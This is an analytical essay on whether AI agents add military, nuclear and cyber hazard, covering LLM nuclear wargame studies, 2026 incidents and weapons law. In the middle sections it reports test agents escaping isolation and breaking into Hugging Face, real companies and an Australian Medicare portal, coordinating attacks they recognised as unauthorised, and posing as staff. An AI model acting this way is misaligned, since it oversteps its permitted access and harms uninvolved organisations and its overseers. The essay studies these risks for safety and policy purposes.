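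Better software can make this worse. Nobody relies on a system that is right half the time, but it is hard to contradict one that is right nine times out of ten. In a missile-warning centre, the danger depends on two quantities:

false alarms believed per year = false alarms per year × share that officers believe

A system that gives fewer false alarms could still be more dangerous if officers trust it more. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old system gives ten false alarms a year and officers believe 1 in 1,000 of them. They would believe a false alarm once every 100 years on average. If a new system gives only one false alarm a year but officers believe 1 in 50, they would believe one every 50 years, or twice as often.

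In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The system didn't use machine learning, so the danger is older than AI. Horowitz worries that a future officer might believe a false alarm, or that a government might trust its software enough to remove the officer.

He also says that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones, and that this raises the risk of a hidden flaw. In the podcast, however, he notes that human officers train on the same simulated data, and that we should ask "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" Measuring added hazard requires the same comparison. He is fairly confident that software could learn to recognise a missile launch, since a launch is a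 distinct event.

The comparison between people and software isn't quite even, though, because Petrov also drew on general knowledge about war that a program trained only to recognise launches wouldn't have. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than the handful of missiles on his screen.

Training may reduce automation bias. Horowitz describes an experiment with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he expects a similar pattern over the life of a technology, with users overestimating it at first, perhaps underestimating it later, and ideally learning what it can do. The same warning software could therefore be dangerous early on and helpful later. But nuclear officers would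 learn slowly, because experience can show them how often the software raises false alarms but not how well it detects a real attack.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders usually see the likely deaths of their own soldiers as a reason not to attack. If agents replace crews, fewer soldiers are at risk, and leaders may approve attacks they would otherwise have rejected. The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons gave this as one reason for concern. Remotely piloted drones already keep pilots away from danger, so an agent adds to this effect only if it lets a state send more machines or send them where radio links don't work.

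The loss of a machine can also be easier to accept than the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have been under more pressure to retaliate if a crew had died. Uncrewed machines might therefore make clashes more common but each clash less likely to grow. One case can't show which effect is larger, and the evidence for this mechanism is among the weakest of the five.

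### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Governments protect these forces mainly by hiding them on submarines at sea and on missile launchers that move by road.

Horowitz describes how AI could make nuclear forces harder to hide. Drones could watch roads, and sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Software could combine the reports quickly enough to follow the targets, and accurate conventional missiles could then destroy them. A government that expected this might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. Or it might give local commanders advance authority to launch, in case an attack kills the national leaders. Both policies protect against a surprise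 attack but make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

This can happen even if the tracking doesn't work, because a government acts on its fears. Successful tracking would be difficult. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an attacker must follow each launcher long enough for a weapon to reach it, and an attacker who missed even a few could still suffer nuclear retaliation.

They mainly argued that states are more willing to accept risky automation when they doubt that they could retaliate without it. They also suggested that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. In his 2026 article, Horowitz keeps the argument about retaliation and also considers how trust changes over time. He worries more about North Korea than about the United States, because the United States has secure forces and doesn't want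 AI deep inside its nuclear command. But he admits that he has no idea what North Korea's leaders think about AI.

The Soviet Perimeter system provides some historical support. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Russia has also announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so its interest in such systems suggests that the number of warheads matters less than how secure its leaders feel.

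In this mechanism, the agent may be on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, while the added danger comes from the opponent's nuclear forces. An engineer who examined the drone, including its software and sensors, would find nothing that could kill anyone.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can't run experiments on real nuclear crises, so they have asked large language models to play governments in simulated ones.

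In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model ran eight fictional nations in each simulation. A simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and the copies could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three scenarios, 150 in all. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

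The table gives nuclear actions as a share of all actions:

| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4 Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

The small percentages are misleading because each simulation contained hundreds of actions. GPT-3.5's 0.21 percent is an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 Base took about 20, and its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." However, its developer had not trained it to follow instructions or avoid harm, so it is a poor guide to the products people use.

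Rivera and colleagues also scored each nation's actions, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario, and in some runs a model's score jumped by more than half in a single turn. All the models built up their armed forces. The researchers suggest the models may have learned from books on international relations, which discuss escalation more than de-escalation, but they didn't test this. They call the study a proof of concept, and it had no human players for comparison.

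*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to the same crisis, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. In the scenario, many small Chinese vessels face an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. Players first set rules for using a new AI weapon. Whatever they decide, the weapon then misfires and kills Chinese crew members, and the players have to plan what to do next.

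GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was also the most confrontational of the three, so matching the experts on more actions didn't make a model safer. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

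Most players became aggressive after the misfire, including people. The difference was clearest among teams that had begun with steps to calm the crisis:

| Player | Chance of aggressive action after a calm first move |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |

The human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 percent, so GPT-4 may not differ from the experts. The models were less aggressive in other respects. For example, all three were more likely than people to choose a rule of holding fire unless fired upon. The study is therefore weaker evidence of machine aggression than some later summaries suggest.

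It is stronger evidence that the models were poor substitutes for a group of advisers. Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary officials, who rarely disagreed. Describing all six as pacifists, or as "aggressive sociopaths", did not significantly change their decisions. A leader who asked such a model for several opinions might get the same opinion several times.

### The 95 percent figure

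In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

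Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 percent of games, or 20 of the 21. This means that at least one side reached 450 or more on a scale of thirty options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. Not every option above 450 uses a nuclear weapon:

| Score | Option | Does it use a nuclear weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces | No |
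| 450 | Strike a military target | Yes |
| 575 | Strike a base in the opponent's homeland | Yes |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes | Yes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities | No |
| 950 | Give a final warning | No |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes |

A game could therefore count towards the 95 percent even if no weapon went off. Payne also added random accidents, which moved some nuclear-level actions one to three steps up the scale. An accident could turn a threat at 350 into a strike at 450. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Accidents caused two of these wars, and Gemini deliberately chose the third.

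The rules encouraged escalation too. The side that chose the higher action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had crossed the 450 mark. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could win a war that would ruin both countries in reality. One scenario told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

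Some results are harder to explain by the scoring. Eight of the thirty options were concessions, but no model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing badly. Opponents also backed down only about a quarter of the time after nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was cautious. But the deadline games also had different stories, some more threatening, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The results also aren't evidence about hurried thinking, because the model followed the same reasoning steps in both kinds of game.

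Payne's games also give some evidence that outcomes depend on which systems play each other. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than hinting at nuclear use. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. There was only one game for each pairing, so chance could explain part of the difference.

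The main gap is the lack of human players. People playing for territory under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often. Without that baseline, we can't use the 95 percent figure to measure how much hazard the models added, and it isn't the probability that an AI adviser would cause a nuclear war.

### The component view's reply

A defender of the component view can reply that people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that leaders want to keep their options open, and that armed forces test critical systems rigorously because they want them to work. Payne himself writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions."

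This is a good reply to the fear that a chatbot will launch missiles, but it is less convincing on whether the human decision-maker will have accurate information. Horowitz expects armed forces to use AI widely in the sensors that support conventional war. Nuclear commanders rely on some of the same sensors, so a president could keep full authority and still make a decision based on a false report.

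The simulations are also very different from real command systems, which include intelligence services, rival advisers, phone lines to the enemy and leaders who fear for their own families. But armed forces have begun to use general-purpose models in planning, and the simulations show that a model's restraint in one setting may not last in another. That is a reason to test a model in many kinds of crisis before relying on its advice.

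Machines also shortened the time leaders had to decide long before AI agents existed. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, and ballistic missiles cut this to about half an hour. The United States and the Soviet Union responded partly by hiding missiles on submarines, so that a leader could wait out an attack and still retaliate. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the US military also tried replacing human players in wargames with early computer models, and nuclear use in the games went up.

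Most of this section's mechanisms fit the component view's claims that existing arsenals limit how much a war could destroy and that agents change how likely war is. They fit less well with its claim that rules should attach to the weapon, because inspectors who counted every warhead and launcher would learn nothing about the software that tracks them or how much the officers in a warning centre trust their screens.

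### The 2024 US-China statement

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects the agreement to the most familiar fear about AI and nuclear weapons, which is that leaders might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and it created no inspections. Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, because the software in a command centre isn't visible from outside. Biden left office two months later, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by the agreement. Neither government appears to have renounced it, and Horowitz still cited it in 2026 as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

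The statement also doesn't address most of the mechanisms. It covers the final decision but not warning software, drones that track launchers or the speed of a conventional war. North Korea, the country that worries Horowitz most, isn't part of it.

Horowitz suggests that governments could agree to keep humans involved in early-warning systems. He also proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. If two patrol drones collided, each side could then explain its drone's actions before the other decided how to respond.

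## Can an AI agent do harm without being given a weapon or vehicle?

The component view assumes that an agent can affect only the machine it is connected to. That is reasonable for a guidance module in a drone's camera mount, which has nothing else to control. It is much less reasonable for an agent that works through a computer network, which also connects to other people's machines. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, broke into other organisations' computers. None of these agents had a weapon or a vehicle, and nobody had told them to attack those organisations.

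### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company attributed an intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but couldn't say who was running it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to break into software supplied for the test and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet, but they got online, exchanged messages and searched other companies' computers for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one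 of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

Hugging Face found that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and reported the attack to law enforcement. The evidence for this incident is unusually good because the victim described it before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then checked its findings with the security firm CrowdStrike. Three outside researchers also spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

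Much of the attack was pointless even as cheating. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already worked out the right flag from material online. But they had also read that the test checks how a solver found the flag, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and the attack didn't improve their scores. An engineer who correctly concluded beforehand that the agents had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face would still have failed to predict the attack.

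Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Part of the hazard came from the messages between agents, as it does when drones pass a false identification to one another, so testing one agent alone might have missed it.

### The breaches Anthropic found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of those runs, versions of its Claude model had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

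These runs were also hacking exercises set in fictional companies. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of a live database | Continued the attack every time |
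| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | 15 outside computers that ran its malicious software package, including one at a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model, in one run | One company's internet application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

Leveson considers a wrong model of the situation the most common cause of unsafe commands, and Mythos 5's reasoning is an example. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then took the computers' date, 2026, as evidence that the scene was staged. Its package stayed online for about an hour, and it used credentials stolen from the security company to get further into that company's systems.

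Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude was doing the task it had been given under a false description of its surroundings. This is partly convincing, since a human tester with the same briefing might also have attacked the wrong company at first. But Anthropic also thinks the effort needed to publish the package would probably have alerted a person. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse, because it recognised in its reasoning in all four runs that the company was real, and in two of them still decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

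Most of this account rests on Anthropic's own records. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Irregular began its own investigation, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

### The Medicare portal

The agents in those tests had instructions to attack something, but an OpenAI agent broke into a government server in Australia while doing ordinary research. OpenAI had asked it to study public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

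Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the agency in charge, Services Australia, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

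OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia confirmed the portal had the weakness OpenAI described, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a broader intrusion. The government announced the breach, but the detailed account of what the agent did comes from OpenAI.

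The agent should be compared with the research assistant it replaced, not with a hacker. Very few research assistants respond to a refused request by breaking into a government server, so the agent added hazard to a job that had almost none. The confirmed harm was small compared with that done by human hackers in Australia, such as those who stole the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank in 2022.

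Nobody at Services Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs, but didn't notify the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The true number of incidents is therefore probably higher than the known count. Even a rate of one intrusion per 100 million runs would mean ten intrusions in a billion runs.

A more recent experiment suggests that impossible tasks can trigger this behaviour. In October 2026 the research firm Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problem set, for administrators' credentials, and some posed as its staff. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on reporting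 by BleepingComputer, adds that Epoch AI couldn't confirm Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because the instructions were extreme, the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in normal work.

### Do agents only speed up human attackers?

People also use agents for deliberate attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

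The security writer Pierluigi Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, argued that in this case people had chosen the targets, designed the campaign and made every strategic decision, while the agent did the routine work faster. By his definition, a technology becomes like a weapon when it delivers targeted, scalable and repeatable harm without needing much expertise or judgment from its user, and he thought AI agents were far from that.

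Paganini described the operations as simulated and the agent as specially trained for attacks, but Anthropic had reported a real campaign that used its ordinary programming product. The mistake weakens his argument, because he relied partly on the months of expert work needed to train an attacking agent, and the spies didn't have to do that work.

Acceleration is also a serious hazard in itself. If people's time is what limits a team, the number of campaigns it can run grows as the agent takes over more of the work:

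campaigns compared with before = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

If a team has to do only 20 percent of the work itself, it can run five times as many campaigns, and at 10 percent it can run ten times as many. Letting one operator fly more drones has the same effect. Hugging Face likewise warned that such tools reduce the resources needed for a sustained attack.

In cases from late 2026, people did even less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an intrusion that the security firm Malbear Labs reconstructed from more than 70 session transcripts. The operator chose a target network, put three computers off limits and otherwise sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". The agent changed its methods without asking. It also reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear didn't say whether it had confirmed this with any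 victim. The operator still supplied the purpose, as Paganini would expect, but contributed little of the expertise that his definition requires.

Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article, describes an attack that Google reported in November 2026. Russian-speaking hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites using agents that found and exploited weaknesses without human involvement. Google thought this was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. In the newest case, from December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

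Paganini's prediction that full automation was far off proved wrong after about a year. His point about purpose still fits Google's case, where the people who built the agents wanted to attack someone, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face case. An accelerator speeds up an attack that somebody has chosen, or makes it cheaper, but nobody had chosen to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) accordingly treated the breach as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

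Agents also help defenders work faster. Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then used an open model on its own computers.

### Helping people obtain weapons

An agent could also do harm by helping a person make a weapon, even if it never controls one. The greatest concern is biological weapons, because a model might give beginners some of the knowledge that usually takes years of training to acquire.

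The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

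The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with models making success anywhere from about four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely.

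People with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without models, though chance could explain the difference. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeeded with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with a model, but the true figure could be from about 46 to 155.

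The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A strong score on a written biology test is therefore poor evidence that a model can help a beginner complete laboratory work. But the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or the more capable models released since.

AI companies have had to act without waiting for such trials. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

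Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, saying that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues measured what beginners could do with older models, while Anthropic judged what a newer model could do for groups that already had money and skills. The trial is stronger evidence about its narrow question, since outsiders can't easily check a company's judgement of its own product.

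The component view is also most open to challenge at the threshold for novel weapons. A model that helps someone make a known pathogen changes only how likely the worst possible harm is, because the pathogen still determines how bad that harm could be. Helping to design something worse than any known pathogen would also raise the worst possible harm.

### Is access the hazard?

A defender of the component view can reply that computers and networks were the platform in the 2026 intrusions, and that the danger came from giving agents access to them. An agent on a computer with no network access would have harmed nobody outside it.

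Security practice offers some support for this view. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar defences against another Hugging Face attack, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and giving each account as few permissions as possible. The attacker used known methods, but its speed and autonomy were new. Anthropic says that its models used only basic techniques, and that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude from going online.

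But access alone doesn't explain the outcomes. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and found that it had broken into a real organisation in six of them. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target, while the newer research model stopped. Differences between controllers matter when access is similar, as in the test flight where two programs took turns flying one jet. The comparison is much rougher here, because the exercises differed and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

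Older automation can also spread further than its author intended. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a student, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. But the worm had only a few fixed ways to enter a computer, and anyone could find them by reading its code. Engineers can't list beforehand the ways a general-purpose agent could enter a computer, just as they can't list its functions.

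The reply also changes what "platform" means. If it means the machine that people assigned to the agent, the severity claim is false in these cases. OpenAI assigned its agents isolated test computers, and inspecting them would not have revealed that Hugging Face's data was at risk. If "platform" means whatever the agent can reach, the severity claim is true by definition. An agent can't damage something it hasn't reached, so after any breach a defender of the claim can count the victim's servers as part of the platform.

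The wider definition would still be useful if engineers could work out an agent's reach in advance. That reach depends on the connection people give the agent, the weaknesses in other people's systems, and the agent's own skill. A weak agent and a strong one can start on the same computer with the same connection, and only the strong one may get out of it. Engineers would then have to study the agent to find out what its platform is, whereas they already know which car a steering column will control.

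One way to defend the component view is to fix the boundary beforehand and assume that the agent will reach everything inside it. This works well for a computer with no connection to anything else, because physical separation limits the harm the agent can do directly, however capable it is. But the boundary for an agent with internet access would have to include hospitals, power companies and government offices. Almost every such agent would then get the worst severity rating, so the rating couldn't distinguish a research assistant from a program built for hacking.

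*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a government agency could find the risk from a misaligned model "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by its human staff. The paper recommends adapting measures that agencies already use for employees, such as continuous evaluation and monitoring. An agency that follows this advice limits what an agent can access, as the component view recommends, but also examines the agent itself. The comparison with employees is limited because, unlike them, copies of a model all have the same faults.

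### Could an agent seize a weapon?

The incidents of 2026 are evidence that agents can break into civilian computer systems without orders to attack them. None of the incidents involved a weapon, and they don't show that an agent could take control of one on its own. To do that, an agent would have to reach a military network, gain the authority to command the weapon, and get past any switch that only a person can operate. The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence about the first step but almost none about the other two.

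Some weapons would be very hard to take over this way. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia could not receive new commands in flight, and neither can a drone that jamming has already cut off, so an intruder would have to change the software before launch.

Fleets that receive updates over a network are more exposed. The US Air Force wants to send new behaviour to all its robot wingmen at once, and an agent that could alter such an update wouldn't have to seize the aircraft one by one. Computer intrusions can have physical effects, as the remote takeover of a Jeep showed. Інше ТВ mentions a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration in 2026, partly blamed on Iran, but doesn't connect them with AI agents.

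Armed forces could test the danger by building a sealed copy of a weapon's network, starting an agent on an ordinary office computer inside it, and counting how often the agent reaches the firing controls. A good result would apply only to the agent they tested, so they would need to repeat the test with each more capable model, even if the weapon and its network stayed the same.

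## Do laws and treaties regulate the agent or the weapon?

The same AI agent can come under strict military rules or almost none, depending on what it controls. Governments wrote most of these rules for weapons, so the rules usually cover an agent only when it is part of a weapon. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, for example, excludes software that acts only in cyberspace, so it wouldn't cover agents like those that broke into Hugging Face even if the Pentagon ran them. Where the rules do apply, some regulate the software more closely than the explosive, which fits poorly with the component view's claim that rules should attach to the platform.

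### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers armed machines and guided munitions but not unarmed machines. It therefore applies to a program that flies an armed drone but not to the same program when it flies an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The directive replaced a 2012 version, and Sari (2026), a legal paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the 2023 text.

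The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The weapon must finish its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new.

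The level of scrutiny a weapon gets depends mainly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. By this test, a Ukrainian guidance module that follows the truck a pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous. A drone that looks for any propane tank at a gas station, as the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did, is autonomous.

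Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The officials check that the weapon's design limits the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, that engineers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden missile or aircraft attacks. Patriot, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, including a Tornado, is one of these systems. The exemption makes sense because crews have so little time to respond to a ballistic missile, but the crew that misjudged the Tornado was also short of time. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon.

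The 2023 version also requires an approved weapon to be approved again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from before. Scharre called this addition "particularly consequential". A larger warhead isn't on the list, although it would still have to pass the ordinary legal and safety reviews. For this one decision, American policy treats the danger as coming from what the software does and where, and hardly at all from how powerful the weapon is.

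The directive also requires testers to show, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming helps if a drone starts to attack ambulances, but it also lets an army introduce a new fault quickly. The directive addresses this risk by requiring further tests after later software changes, to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

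### When does an update make a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a similar review. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Turkey hasn't joined either, and told UN talks in September 2026 that it would conduct reviews only as its own obligations required, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

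The article doesn't define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has long advised states to review an existing weapon again if a modification changes how it functions. Such changes are often easy to judge in hardware, since a new warhead comes with drawings and a test record, but they are harder to judge in software.

Suppose a state has approved a drone that attacks armoured vehicles, and its engineers then prepare three updates:

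- One corrects the battery display. It has no effect on targeting, so few lawyers would ask for a new review.
- One adds fuel trucks to the list of targets. The airframe and the explosive stay the same, but the drone will now attack different things, often with civilian drivers nearby. This needs a review.
- One retrains the recognition model on more pictures of the same armoured vehicles. Nobody intends to change what the drone attacks, but retraining alters numbers throughout the model, and the new version might mistake an ambulance that the old one recognised.

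A draft text from the UN talks, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. A state can't tell whether the retraining in the third update had a significant effect without testing the new model, so it must do much of the review to learn whether one is required. It could run a fixed set of tests on every update and have lawyers review the update if the results changed, but the tests would miss any mistake that their images didn't trigger.

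Frequent updates make the problem worse. If a full review takes three months and engineers issue an update every two weeks, six more updates will be waiting when the first review ends. An army at war will be tempted to call most of them minor to avoid full reviews.

### How the UN talks define an autonomous weapon

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to discuss what an agreement might contain.

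The draft of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Many delegations wanted to drop the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, partly because the laws of war don't sort weapons by lethality. The chair kept the word, but the draft also covers weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

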